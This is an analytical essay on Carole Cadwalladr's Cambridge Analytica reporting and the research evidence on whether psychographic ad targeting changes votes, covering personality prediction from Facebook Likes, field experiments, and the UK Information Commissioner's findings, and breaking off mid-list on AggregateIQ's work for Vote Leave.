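# Carole Cadwalladr and the dispute over whether psychographic targeting sways voters

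## 2013–2019: What Cadwalladr said Cambridge Analytica could do

Carole Cadwalladr is a British journalist who wrote for *The Observer*, a London Sunday newspaper, from 2005 to 2025. Her best-known work concerns Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge and sold campaigns a way of sorting voters by personality. Hardly anyone now defends how the firm got the data. But many researchers who accepted her account of the data abuse disagreed with her about whether the firm's methods could change how people vote. They thought the firm had exaggerated what its methods could do and that its opponents had believed the claims. The same question has since come up about AI systems, which can write a different message for every reader.

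SCL Group, a British military contractor, created Cambridge Analytica as its brand for American work. Robert Mercer, an American hedge-fund billionaire, paid for it. Steve Bannon, who later ran Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, was its vice president, and Alexander Nix was its chief executive. Christopher Wylie, research director from mid-2013 to late 2014, explained in his *Written Statement to the United States Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2018) that the brand had no employees and that SCL's staff did the work. Most accounts therefore treat the two as one firm.

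Cadwalladr was a feature writer with no background in investigations. Two earlier press articles about Cambridge Analytica's Facebook data had drawn little notice by the time she wrote "Robert Mercer: the big data billionaire waging war on mainstream media" (26 February 2017) and "The great British Brexit robbery" (7 May 2017). After the Mercer article, she messaged the former employees she could find on LinkedIn. According to *The Investigator*, a 2019 profile of her in Columbia Journalism Review, one of them eventually told her to look for Wylie, and she spent a year persuading him to go on the record. *The Observer* published his account over the weekend of 17 March 2018, in a news story and a long interview, "I made Steve Bannon's psychological warfare tool". *The New York Times* and Channel 4 News ran their own reports alongside it. Mark Zuckerberg was questioned in Congress within weeks,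 and Cambridge Analytica shut down that May.

### The method, step by step

Psychographics means sorting people by psychological traits, while older methods sort them by age, sex or place. Cambridge Analytica used the Big Five, the standard description of personality in academic psychology, which scores each person on openness to new experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (roughly, how easily someone worries or gets upset). The initials spell OCEAN, the name the firm preferred. Nix argued in a 2016 lecture, quoted in Fox 5 NY's *Can big data analysis swing a political election?*, that "it's personality that drives behavior", and that behaviour in turn influences votes.

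The practical obstacle is that no campaign can get a whole electorate to fill in a personality questionnaire. The FTC (2019), the American consumer protection regulator, dated the firm's way round this to late 2013 or early 2014. In its complaint against the firm, it described how Nix and his colleagues learned of work at the University of Cambridge that predicted people's Big Five scores from their Facebook profiles. The firm then went about it like this:

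1. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge, ran a personality quiz through a Facebook app called GSRApp. Quiz-takers received a small fee, in some cases a dollar or two, as Wylie told the American radio programme Fresh Air (2019). Almost half of them at first refused to share their Facebook data, according to an explanatory note by the FTC, and the app then gave them a false assurance that it would not collect anything that identified them.
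2. The app copied each quiz-taker's Likes, meaning the public pages on which that person had clicked Facebook's "Like" button. It copied the Likes of the quiz-taker's friends too. The friends had agreed to nothing, but Facebook's settings at the time let apps do this.
3. For the quiz-takers, the firm now held both Likes and personality scores, so it could train a model to predict one from the other. In a simple model of this kind, each page carries a weight for each trait. A Like for a salsa club might add a little to someone's predicted extraversion and a Like for a chess forum might take a little off. Adding up the weights gives a predicted score for any friend who never saw the quiz.
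4. Staff matched the scores to US voter records, which contain names and addresses. This turned a Facebook profile into a voter whom a campaign could find.
5. Copywriters produced different advertisements for different personality types, and the campaign showed each voter the version for that voter's type.

The scheme was large because it reached app users' friends. LexBlog's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook Users* (2019) gives the regulator's figures of 250,000 to 270,000 app users and another 50 to 65 million people reached through them. Wylie's rule of thumb was about 300 extra profiles per quiz-taker, which would give about 81 million for 270,000 users, before removing people counted more than once. Facebook's upper estimate, which Cadwalladr uses, was 87 million.

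To illustrate the last step with an invented example, suppose a candidate promises to keep a small town's emergency department open, and the campaign tailors its appeal for that same promise to voters' predicted personalities. Voters with high predicted neuroticism see an ambulance on an empty road at night with the words "The next hospital is 40 minutes away. Do you have 40 minutes?" Voters with high predicted conscientiousness see a row of nurses with the words "You've paid for this hospital for thirty years. Don't let them hand it over."

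This is psychographic targeting, a special case of microtargeting, the much more common practice of showing different political messages to small groups chosen from data about them. A campaign could send the hospital advertisement to everyone over 60 within ten miles, or ask Facebook to find users who resemble its existing supporters, without considering anybody's personality. Cambridge Analytica claimed to be new in using data to decide what the advertisement should say. Brittany Kaiser, a former employee, described the difference to the propaganda researcher Emma Briant. *Written evidence submitted by Dr Emma Briant*, which went to Parliament, quotes Kaiser as saying that earlier Republican campaigns would use data to divide voters into segments and would then "decide themselves what those segments wanted to hear". Kaiser had been selling the product, so her account partly repeats the sales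 pitch, but the distinction is real.

The grand version of the claim also began with the firm. *We've modeled every personality of every voter in the United States* (Miller, 2015), a post from November 2015, takes its title from the firm's boast and reprints an exchange in which Nix told a reporter that he could already predict her personality. In *I Was Just Flabbergasted* (Bourg and Jacoby, 2018), Sam Woolley, who studies political manipulation online, says that Cambridge Analytica staff at a small meeting in New York during the 2016 primaries claimed they could manipulate people's psyches through individual targeting. The firm had therefore been advertising its powers for more than a year when Cadwalladr began to warn about them.

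### Wylie's account

Wylie's testimony is the closest thing to an inside account of how the firm built its system. Bannon oversaw the programme, Project Ripon, which ran from 2013 to 2015. Its budget was several million dollars, about $1 million of which went on Kogan's data collection. Wylie told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the firm looked for "mental and emotional vulnerabilities" in narrow groups of Americans and targeted them with material that would stir up neuroticism, paranoia and racial bias. He said this was not comparable to ordinary marketing because the firm used rumour, disinformation and compromising material.

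Neuroticism is the only Big Five trait among the three things on that list. Wylie seems to have had in mind a looser process than the five steps above, in which the firm searched for susceptible people using whatever signal worked. On Fresh Air he named approval of physical punishment for children as one of the strongest predictors of sympathy with the far right. He also said the firm drew its targets into Facebook groups with names like those of local patriotic clubs, then staged meetings in small bars and coffee shops, where even 50 people would look like a crowd. If that is right, much of the firm's influence would have come from people meeting one another, which a test of personality-matched advertisements would not measure.

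He told the senators that the claim that profiling does not work contradicted "copious amounts of peer-reviewed literature", and that Facebook itself had applied for a patent on inferring users' personalities from their communications. The patent application is weak evidence because it suggests only that Facebook thought personality could be inferred, not that profiling could change votes. The literature is a better argument, though psychologists and political scientists disagreed about how broadly its findings applied.

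Wylie left the firm in late 2014, about a year and a half before the Brexit referendum and two years before Trump's election. He told the senators that he had never worked directly on any of the firm's American campaigns. He knew only from internal documents that it offered "voter disengagement", which he understood to mean discouraging Black Americans from voting. He witnessed first-hand how the firm got the data and what it hoped to do with it, but his account of what it did in 2016 is based mostly on what he read or heard.

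### Cadwalladr's four claims

In April 2019, Cadwalladr gave a fifteen-minute talk at the TED conference, *Facebook's role in Brexit*, in which she put her case to the heads of Facebook, Google and Twitter by name. Arron Banks, the main funder of the Leave.EU campaign, later sued her for libel over a different statement in the talk. Across the talk and her interviews, she made four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

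1. Cambridge Analytica took the data without consent. This is the best supported of the four. In December 2019 the FTC announced its opinion that the firm had harvested the data by deception. The firm had filed for bankruptcy and never answered the complaint, so nobody argued the other side, but Nix and Kogan both settled. Wylie had also kept proof that the firm paid for the data. He "literally had the receipts", Cadwalladr recalled in Democracy Now!'s *These Companies Are Not Your Friend* (2025).

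2. The firm used the data to profile voters and target them. In the talk she put it in terms of fear: Wylie had told her that the firm profiled people to understand what each of them was afraid of, the better to aim Facebook advertisements at them. The FTC alleged much the same sequence without the fear, from Likes to personality scores to voter records to targeted advertising. How much the scores shaped the advertisements that voters saw in 2016 is harder to establish, and the British data protection regulator later spent a long time on the firm's models.

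3. The same company and the same techniques served both Trump and Brexit. The American half is not in doubt, since the firm worked for Trump's campaign. For the British half she had two lines of evidence. A man close to Leave.EU, one of the campaigns for leaving the European Union, had told her over coffee that Cambridge Analytica worked for it. And there was AggregateIQ, a small Canadian firm that built software for SCL and placed online advertisements for Vote Leave, the official campaign.

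4. Voters were manipulated, and democracy was damaged. She told the technology executives that liberal democracy was broken and that they had broken it. Six years later, on Democracy Now!, she said the 2018 story had frightened people because a company could have "this kind of power to manipulate them without them knowing".

A reader could accept the first of these in full and still doubt the last. Most of her academic critics did exactly that.

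### Personality profiles and "persuadable" voters

Cadwalladr's talk begins in Ebbw Vale, a former steel town in South Wales where 62 percent had voted to leave the EU. People there told her that they were fed up with immigrants, though the town had one of the lowest rates of immigration in the country. After her article appeared, a local woman wrote to her about frightening ads on Facebook, especially about Turkey. Cadwalladr looked for them but found nothing, because Facebook kept no public archive of political ads. Parliament later got Facebook to hand some over. One claimed that Turkey's 76 million people were joining the EU, though Turkey was formally only a candidate and was not close to joining.

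These were Vote Leave's advertisements. Cadwalladr said the campaign had shown them only to a "tiny sliver" of people it judged persuadable, and had paid for them partly with money it had passed through another campaign group in breach of the spending limit. Vote Leave later agreed to pay a fine. A few minutes later in the talk, she turned to Cambridge Analytica, Wylie and the 87 million profiles, and told the audience that Brexit and Trump were the work of the same people using the same data.

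Nothing in Cadwalladr's talk establishes that Vote Leave used stolen personality profiles to choose who saw the Turkey advertisement. She did not quite say that it had, though a listener could easily infer it. A campaign can target a warning about Turkish immigration without neuroticism scores, because ordinary microtargeting can find persuadable voters from their age, their location and the pages they follow. The Facebook profiles that Kogan's app collected were used to score American voters. AggregateIQ connects the two stories, but a shared contractor is evidence of a business relationship and does not show that British advertisements relied on the American profiles. The UK's Information Commissioner later examined that question.

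Other people's summaries made it even less clear what Cadwalladr had claimed. WFAE's *Carole Cadwalladr* (2019), an American public radio page introducing the talk, credits her with discovering that misleading Facebook advertisements had "a massive impact" on how people voted.

Early in the talk, Cadwalladr complained that "we have no idea who saw what ads or what impact they had", and that Facebook had the answers and would not release them. The complaint was fair, but it is hard to reconcile with her conclusion that the advertisements broke liberal democracy, which nobody could establish without knowing what the advertisements did.

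Cadwalladr can be read as consistent, because much of her case is about rules. Britain limits what campaigns may spend, and those limits mean little if money can go into advertisements that regulators cannot see and reporters cannot look up. A referendum held on those terms is arguably unfair even if no votes changed. Cadwalladr fell back on roughly this argument when Anya Pearson asked her in 2018 for empirical evidence of an effect on the result. In *It Honestly Feels Like We're in the Middle of a Government Cover-Up*, Pearson records an answer about the link between Cambridge Analytica and AggregateIQ, and about four Leave campaigns hiring the same obscure Canadian company when the law forbade them to coordinate. The answer is serious, but it does not address whether the advertisements changed votes. Cadwalladr plainly believed they did, since she called them a "fire hose of disinformation"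 and stressed that the vote turned on one percent of the electorate.

In the talk, she wished good luck to anyone who objected that these were just a few advertisements and that people are too smart to fall for them. Columbia Journalism Review describes a fuller reply she gave to a German television interviewer. She said that people who doubt the effect are thinking of billboards and television spots that everyone sees, whereas targeted advertisements go to a few people the campaign has identified as persuadable, and most of the country never knows they exist. Vote Leave's advertisements, she said, arrived in the last day or two before the vote, when the illegal money was being spent. She called the idea that all this had no impact "farcical".

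This argument is partly right. Someone who never saw the advertisements cannot easily judge them, and in a close contest a campaign does not need to move many people. Leave won by about 1.27 million votes, so some 635,000 people, or 1.4 percent of the electorate, could have reversed the result by changing sides. But the smaller the audience, the larger the share of it that the advertisements have to win over. If the "sliver" had been five million people, about one in eight would have had to switch because of what they saw on Facebook. "Persuadable" is also only the campaign's guess about a person before the advertisement runs. Advertisements that won over 20,000 people would disprove the claim of "no impact", but Leave would have won without them.

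## 2017–2019: What researchers said about whether the method worked

For Cambridge Analytica's method to win votes, three things had to be true. The firm had to predict people's personalities from their Likes, and advertisements matched to those personalities had to persuade better than ordinary ones. That advantage also had to hold up in an election, where most voters have picked a side long before they see any advertisement. By 2018 researchers had evidence on all three, though it was strongest on prediction and weakest on elections.

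### Predicting personality from Likes

The basic research predates Kogan's work for the firm. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, studied 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their Likes through a Facebook app called myPersonality. Most had also taken a personality test. The researchers reduced each person's Likes (170 on average) to 100 numbers and built a model that used those numbers to predict the test scores of people left out of its training data.

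They measured accuracy as a correlation, which is 0 when predictions are useless and 1 when they are perfect. The correlation was 0.43 for openness and 0.40 for extraversion. None of the other three traits exceeded 0.30, including neuroticism, which matters most to a campaign built on fear. Later studies did about as well. When Azucar and colleagues pooled them, the correlation for neuroticism was 0.33, according to *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*.

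To see what 0.3 is worth, suppose a campaign splits voters at the median into a more neurotic half and a less neurotic half. If the scores follow a bell curve, the share of people it puts in the correct half is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation. For r = 0.3 this gives about 60 percent, and tossing a coin gives 50. For openness, at 0.43, it gives 64 percent.

Part of the error comes from the test. People who took the openness questionnaire twice got scores that correlated at only 0.50, so Likes may track the underlying trait better than 0.43 suggests. Supporters of the method could also point to a 2015 study in which an algorithm using Likes predicted test scores better than people's friends did. Faye Flam pointed out in Bloomberg View's *The Shaky Science Behind Cambridge Analytica's Psychographics* that the friends had not done very well. Their guesses correlated with the scores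 at about 0.5, against 0.56 for the algorithm. Even at 0.56, a campaign dividing people into the top and bottom halves of test scores would put nearly one in three in the wrong half.

Kogan, who built the firm's dataset, thought it was close to worthless. In *Testimony of Dr Aleksandr Kogan* (2018), he told a Senate subcommittee that he had passed on about 30 million personality profiles and that there was "almost no chance this data could have been helpful to a political campaign". He said Facebook's own tools were a far better way to reach people by personality. He had an obvious motive to play down the data, since he was by then at the centre of a scandal about it. In a BBC interview, which On the Media replayed in *How Facebook Helped Trump...Without Cambridge Analytica*, he guessed that the profiles were six times more likely to get everything wrong about a person than to get everything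 right.

Kogan's figure does not necessarily mean the model did worse than guessing. Suppose the firm sorted people into thirds on each of the five traits, and that the traits are independent. Guessing would then get all five wrong 32 times as often as all five right. If predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.3, the ratio would fall to about five. His figure is therefore compatible with a model that beats chance on every trait but gets all five right for only about one person in 75.

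Likes predicted party and race much better than they predicted personality. Kosinski and colleagues' model correctly distinguished a randomly chosen Democrat from a randomly chosen Republican 85 percent of the time, and a Black American from a white American 95 percent of the time. A campaign with access to people's Likes could learn more about their politics by predicting it directly than by predicting their personality first.

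### Testing matched advertisements

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, by Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), provides the main field evidence that matching ads to personality works. Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers used the myPersonality data to find pages whose fans were unusually extraverted or introverted, then asked Facebook to advertise to people associated with at least one of those pages. For example, they used "Making People Laugh" to reach extraverts and "Stargate" to reach introverts. This method did not require individual users' profiles, so an advertiser could have done the same without Kogan's data.

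Their three campaigns reached more than 3.5 million people:

- The first sold cosmetics for a British beauty retailer to women aged 18 to 40. Designers made five advertisements for extraverts and five for introverts. Entrepreneur's *Your Facebook Likes Can Tell Advertisers If You're an Introvert or Extrovert* gives two of the slogans: "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)", over women at a party, and "Beauty doesn't have to shout", over a woman on her own. Both audiences got both kinds.
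- The second promoted a crossword app in the same way, with one advertisement for people high in openness and one for people low in it.
- The third promoted a puzzle game to the company's usual audience, fans of similar games, who turned out to be rather introverted. The company's standard text began "Ready? FIRE!" The researchers tested it against "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?"

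The published summary speaks of up to 40 percent more clicks and up to 50 percent more purchases. The click figure comes from the crossword app. In the cosmetics campaign, matching made no difference to clicks, though it did affect how many people bought something. In absolute terms, the sales and installs look like this:

| Campaign | Tailored advertisement, per 100,000 people reached | Comparison, per 100,000 | Ratio |
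|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetics (purchases) | 15 | 10 (mismatched) | 1.54 |
| Crossword app (installs) | 661 | 507 (mismatched) | 1.31 |
| Puzzle game (installs) | 374 | 324 (standard text) | 1.15 |

Of the 3.13 million women who saw the cosmetics advertisements, 390 bought anything. Matching the advertisements to personality produced about 53 extra sales per million women. The retailer still benefited, because its advertising cost per sale fell from roughly £12.70 to £8.10.

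Kogan cited these low rates to the Senate as evidence that such advertising barely works. The rates alone do not show this, since nearly all online advertising has low rates and an advertisement can sway a voter who never clicks on it. But when only one person in 10,000 buys a product, a 50 percent increase in sales does not show that similar advertising would win over 50 percent more voters.

The ratio of 1.54 also overstates the benefit of matching, because it compares matched advertisements with mismatched ones. A sensible advertiser who knew nothing about personality would run whichever advertisement did best overall, which for the cosmetics was the introvert set. Showing that set to both audiences in equal numbers would have produced about 136 sales per million. Matching would have produced 151, or 11 percent more. For the crossword app, matching would not have helped, because the advertisement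 for people low in openness did slightly better than the other one even among people high in openness.

The sociologist Duncan Watts, then at Microsoft Research, made a similar point to Bloomberg View, which reported that the openness advertisements had done at least 30 times better than the extraversion ones, so the quality of the advertisement mattered far more than any targeting. The general point is right, but the 30-fold gap is not evidence for it. The openness advertisements promoted a crossword app and the extraversion ones sold cosmetics, so the gap mostly reflects how much easier it is to get someone to install an app than to buy make-up.

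Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised a more basic objection in their 2018 paper, *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*. Facebook's software tries to show each advertisement to the people most likely to respond, whereas a randomised experiment would assign advertisements by chance. The introverts who saw the party picture may therefore have differed from those who saw the quiet one. If they were younger, for example, or less interested in cosmetics, that would explain part of the difference in sales. Matz and colleagues had adjusted for age, but they could not adjust for everything in Facebook's data.

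In *Reply to Eckles et al*, the researchers agreed that delivery software could distort studies like theirs in general, but thought it unlikely to explain their results. The cosmetics figures give them some support. Introverts and extraverts each bought more after seeing the advertisements designed for their own personality type. If Facebook had found keener shoppers for one set of advertisements, that set should have done better with both audiences. Facebook could have found keener shoppers whenever the advertisement matched the audience, but that would be a more specific coincidence.

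Later evidence showed that the problem is common. Moakler, Gordon and Hill (2025) examined 181,890 tests in which advertisers using Meta, Facebook's parent company, compared one campaign with another, and found clear differences between the audiences. They found no meaningful differences in 3,204 tests that used a randomly chosen group who saw no advertisement. The study by Matz and colleagues resembles the first kind. It is unknown whether differences between audiences inflated its results, or by how much.

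The researchers thought they had underestimated the method, because they had used a single Like per person where a firm could use someone's whole history. Kosinski told Stanford Graduate School of Business that the work confirmed psychological targeting was "effective as a tool of digital mass persuasion". None of the three campaigns concerned politics. His claim is defensible for consumer products, though the effect over a good ordinary advertisement looks small.

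### From shopping to voting

A woman who sees an advertisement for a new lipstick probably has no view of it yet, but by October 2016 few Americans had no view of Donald Trump. *Written Testimony of Eitan Hersh* (2018), given to the Senate Judiciary Committee, provides the fullest account of why this difference matters. Hersh, a political scientist at Tufts University, had studied the databases that American campaigns used from 2008 to 2014.

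Hersh distinguished mobilisation, which means getting likely supporters to vote, from persuasion, which means changing someone's mind. Data helps a good deal with mobilisation. Public records show who is registered with which party and who skipped the last election, and he thought Facebook data could add something in states that do not record party. Persuasion is harder because someone open to an argument on Monday may not be on Thursday, and the effect of a message fades quickly. Campaigns also learn little from experience because the secret ballot prevents them from checking how the people they contacted voted.

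Hersh then criticized an example from one of Nix's presentations, about the firm's work for Ted Cruz in the 2016 Republican primaries. Nix had picked out people who were likely to vote but whose preference the campaign did not know. The firm's models scored them as very low in neuroticism, quite low in openness and slightly conscientious. The firm narrowed the group to those who seemed to care about gun rights, and prescribed a message about guns to suit that personality. Hersh said that nearly all of this, apart from the personality scores, was standard practice. He also said that not knowing whom a person supports has almost nothing to do with whether that person can be persuaded. A voter may have firm views that do not appear in the database.

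Wrong predictions can also hurt a campaign. The campaign models Hersh had studied were wrong about 25 to 30 percent of the time when they identified voters as Black or Hispanic, and he expected personality models to do worse. In experiments with Brian Schaffner, he had found that voters punish a candidate who sends them a message meant for another group, often enough to cancel the gains from reaching the right people. Those experiments used appeals to groups such as gun owners and religious believers, but a cheerful advertisement that reaches a gloomy voter is less obviously misdirected, so the penalty may be smaller.

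Hersh called his scepticism highly uncertain and asked for researchers to have access to Facebook's data. But in written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee after the hearing, he observed that Wylie, as research director, was the person most likely to have tests showing that the profiles were accurate or that the advertisements worked, and had produced none. Wylie had left in 2014 and might not have kept such tests, but a firm with good results would have had every reason to show them to clients.

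The broadest evidence on American campaigns supports the same conclusion. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments, nine of them their own. In these experiments, researchers randomly choose which voters a campaign contacts and compare their choices with those of voters it doesn't contact. The best estimate of the average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. Campaigns could sometimes persuade people months before the vote, but the effect had usually disappeared by election day. One exception was when candidates held unusually unpopular positions and campaigns put great effort into finding voters who would object to them.

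Most of these experiments tested visits, phone calls and post, with little on Facebook advertising and nothing on Cambridge Analytica's profiles. An average of zero can also hide effects on small groups, and discouraging someone from voting differs from changing their mind. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* later addressed both points. The review also gives less reason to doubt an effect on Brexit than on Trump's election, because campaign contact had larger effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot just follow their party, and a referendum is a ballot measure. Cadwalladr could fairly say that the American evidence does not settle the British case.

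### The charge of hype

Some critics had decided well before the 2018 revelations that the firm was mainly good at selling itself. In an essay that appeared in part as Machine Learning Times' *Election Analytics Falacies*, the political communication scholar David Karpf called it the Theranos of political data, after the blood-testing company whose machines could not do what it claimed. Karpf accepted the science of personality but doubted that the firm had a complete set of profiles, or that it had matched them to a Republican voter file that was still being built in 2016. Even if it had done both, someone would have had to write a different message for each of its 32 personality types, and Trump's communications staff was tiny.

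Antonio García Martínez, who used to manage ad targeting at Facebook, objected in a *Wired* article, quoted by Boing Boing, that psychographics was "two noisy predictors chained together". An advertiser first guesses someone's politics from a trait such as conscientiousness, then guesses which Facebook users have that trait. If Likes predict a trait at 0.3 and the trait predicts a political view at 0.2 (an invented figure), the chain predicts the view at 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06. This is a good argument against using personality to find supporters, but a weaker one against using it to word messages for voters the campaign has already found, which was the newer part of Nix's pitch.

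García Martínez thought Facebook was of some use to Trump. He told On the Media that campaigns could upload a list of donors and have Facebook find similar users, known as a lookalike audience. They could also save money by running inflammatory advertisements, since Facebook charged less for those that people clicked on and shared. Neither technique requires anyone's personality score, so Facebook advertising could have helped Trump without psychographic targeting.

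Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology campaigner, argued in Boing Boing's *On the junk science and excellent PR of Cambridge Analytica* that the firm had benefited from a familiar statistical trick, citing relative effects in its pitch and leaving out the absolute ones. He also asked why Amazon, which would use anything that sold more goods, did not use psychographics. The comparison is suggestive, but Amazon already knows what its customers have bought, so it has less need to guess at their personalities. His point about secrecy seems stronger. The firm's researchers never had to show their results to anyone who might find a mistake, so they could have believed their own claims and still been wrong.

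### Could a tiny effect decide a close election?

The usual reply is that a small effect may have been enough, because Trump won the presidency by narrow margins in three states.

The effect of psychographic targeting might be small. Suppose a campaign writes one message for voters high in neuroticism and another for voters low in it. The right version wins one more vote per hundred people than a neutral message would, and the wrong version wins one fewer. If predicted and true neuroticism correlate at 0.3, about 60 percent of people get the right version and 40 percent the wrong one. The net gain over the neutral message is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 percentage points, or about 2,000 votes per million people reached.

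If all of those votes come from the opponent, each changes the margin by two. The last column below shows how many people the campaign would then have had to reach for personality matching alone to account for Trump's lead. Hillary Clinton needed all three states to win.

| State | Trump's margin in 2016 | Votes cast | Audience needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 10,704 | 4.8 million | 2.7 million |
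| Wisconsin | 22,748 | 3.0 million | 5.7 million |
| Pennsylvania | 44,292 | 6.2 million | 11 million |

On these assumptions, matching could have decided Michigan if the campaign had reached more than half the voters there. In Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, the campaign would have had to reach nearly twice as many people as voted in each state. Reversing the Brexit result would have taken 635,000 switched votes, which at 2,000 per million people reached would require an audience of more than 300 million.

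The one-point effects are invented, so the comparison cannot show what happened in 2016. With perfect predictions and the same effects, the campaign would have needed to reach fewer than four million people across the three states, which is quite feasible. At 60 percent accuracy, the benefit would vanish if the wrong version lowered support by one and a half times as much as the right one raised it. The calculation covers only the extra gain from matching and leaves out any effect of the neutral message. A campaign could exceed 60 percent accuracy by contacting only people with extreme predicted scores, but its audience would shrink.

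Doctorow granted that the firm might have supplied enough votes for Trump to win, but said that "so did everything else that moved the needle even a tiny amount". Just 78,000 votes across three states separated the candidates, so many things could each have changed the result, and the narrow margin is not evidence that psychographics in particular did. Hersh, in his written answers, thought there was some evidence for another possible cause, the FBI director James Comey's comments on the investigation into Clinton's emails.

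## 2020–2021: What the Information Commissioner found

In March 2018, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in Britain, seized Cambridge Analytica's computers. This gave it access to evidence that almost everyone else arguing about the firm that year lacked. Elizabeth Denham, the commissioner, had opened an inquiry in 2017 into the political use of personal data. Her staff examined 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents to try to work out how the firm had gathered, combined and used people's data.

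The ICO's "final report", as it is often called, is a letter that Denham sent on 2 October 2020 to Julian Knight, chair of the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee. She described it as her "final written account to Parliament". In Annex 1 she answers questions that MPs had asked her in April 2019, mostly about AggregateIQ. Annex 2 is much more informative and covers what Cambridge Analytica did with its data.

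The ICO (2020) had incomplete evidence. Some devices were encrypted or damaged, and several senior figures refused to give interviews. The firm's staff had also tried to delete Kogan's data, first in early 2016 and again in April 2017, around the time Nix signed a certificate assuring Facebook that all of it was gone. Emails show that staff were unsure whether the deletion had worked, and investigators recovered what looked like excerpts of the data. Still, because staff had tried to erase the data, finding no trace of it in a particular campaign is weaker evidence that the campaign didn't use it.

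### The data and the models

Denham largely confirmed what Cadwalladr had reported about the data, and repeated Facebook's upper estimate of 87 million people affected. She put the number of app users at about 300,000, slightly higher than the FTC had. Cambridge Analytica seems to have received data on far fewer people than the 87 million. Under a June 2014 contract, Kogan's company sold it data on registered American voters, or scores modelled from that data. The sales started with 2.1 million people that autumn and eventually covered about 30 million, as Kogan had told the Senate. The 87 million in Cadwalladr's talk is a reasonable measure of the privacy breach, but it is nearly three times the number of voters the firm could have profiled from what it bought.

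The firm's marketing material claimed "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans." Denham thought this might be an exaggeration. Her staff found a partial inventory from September 2015, which included the following:

| Data | Points per person | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| Voter files | about 50 | 160 million |
| Consumer data from Acxiom and Infogroup | about 500 | 160 million |
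| Consumer data from DataTrust | 3,000 | 100 million |
| Facebook Likes | 570 | 30 million |
| Psychographic scores | 10 | 30 million |

At most 30 million voters could have appeared in every row, and each would have had about 4,130 data points, while a voter in only the first two rows would have had about 550. Other datasets could raise these totals, but they would have to be very large to give 230 million people 5,000 points each. Only ten of the points concerned personality. Nick Confessore, who had worked on the 2018 story for *The New York Times*, wrote in tweets reproduced by Hot Air (2020) that anyone with the money could have bought most of the rest.

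The modelling was also standard data science. Staff downloaded free software libraries and tried different kinds of model to find the combination that predicted best. The ICO saw no proprietary technology in this. The models had some success with people whose data was used to build them, but Denham judged that their accuracy on anyone else was "likely much lower". A model can partly memorise the data used to build it, so a fair test uses data from other people, as Kosinski and colleagues' test did. Denham gave no figures, so nobody can compare the firm's accuracy with theirs.

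Free software can predict very well if the data is good, so the firm's use of standard tools doesn't prove it was harmless, as some critics assumed it did. The finding does count against the idea that Cambridge Analytica had a technique nobody else could copy. That is hardly reassuring, since Denham reconstructed the method mainly to learn whether somebody could repeat it.

The doubts inside the firm are more damaging to its reputation, because they came from people who could see the models' results and had a commercial interest in believing them. Denham found "a degree of scepticism" in company messages about whether the work was accurate or reliable, and concern that the publicity did not match the reality. But she did not quote the messages or say how many employees shared the doubts, and most companies have a few sceptics.

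### From scores to advertisements

The firm matched Kogan's records to voters by name, date of birth and location. An entry might then show a voter's predicted personality, how often they voted and which party they probably supported. The firm also used machine learning to score everyone in the database on partisanship and other matters. Some of these scores drew on Likes for pages such as "the Bible", "National Rifle Association" and "Re-elect President Obama in 2012". The firm was therefore partly predicting politics directly from Likes, which Kosinski and colleagues had found easier than predicting personality. It used the scores to find clusters of similar people a campaign might advertise to.

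Denham's staff could not tell from the digital evidence whether any specific part of a campaign had used Kogan's data, or which data. She understood that at least some of the data had been used in political campaigning, and suspected that this included the 2016 presidential election.

Canadian investigators learned a little more about the firm's American work. For the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of AggregateIQ Data Services Ltd* (2019), federal and provincial regulators searched the British Columbia company's devices and questioned its principals under oath. They found documents showing that AggregateIQ knew it was using voters' OCEAN scores in its work for SCL, which included campaigns in the 2014 midterms and a presidential primary campaign. SCL's campaign software, Ripon, could list voters by personality and other characteristics, and AggregateIQ used lists from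 it to place advertisements on Facebook, so personality scores probably affected who saw some American advertisements. The regulators did not establish that anyone had matched an advertisement's wording to the reader's personality, which Nix had promoted as the new part of the method.

Denham and the Canadians had the job of finding out what companies had done with personal data, so they did not measure whether the advertisements changed anyone's vote. The academic experiments are still better evidence than Denham's letter on whether psychographic targeting works.

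### Brexit and AggregateIQ

Denham was most definite about the referendum. She had found nothing to change her view that Cambridge Analytica was "not involved in the EU referendum campaign in the UK", apart from early enquiries about data belonging to the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned to leave the EU. In Annex 2 she was slightly less categorical, writing that the firm appeared to have done "a limited amount of work" for Leave.EU, analysing UKIP's membership data. Cadwalladr's source on Leave.EU therefore seems to have had some basis for what he told her.

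Denham thought Kogan's profiles could not have played a part, because the ones he passed to the firm described American voters. His app had collected data on at least a million British users, and she found signs that in 2014 the firm and Kogan's company intended to target British voters in the same way, but they do not appear to have done so. The deleted files are less of a problem for this finding than for the findings about American voters, because this one rests partly on the contracts, under which the firm was paying for data on Americans.

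Vote Leave found its audience by other means. Taken together, the British and Canadian accounts show what AggregateIQ did for it:

1. Vote Leave began in April 2016 by describing the sorts of people it thought likely to support leaving the EU. Facebook let advertisers select users by age, location, gender and interests.
2. Vote Leave then supplied the names and email addresses of people who had signed up on its websites. AggregateIQ gave the list to Facebook, which matched it to user accounts so that the campaign could advertise to those people.
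3. Facebook also built a lookalike audience from the same list.
4. AggregateIQ tried out messages on different audiences and measured which did best.

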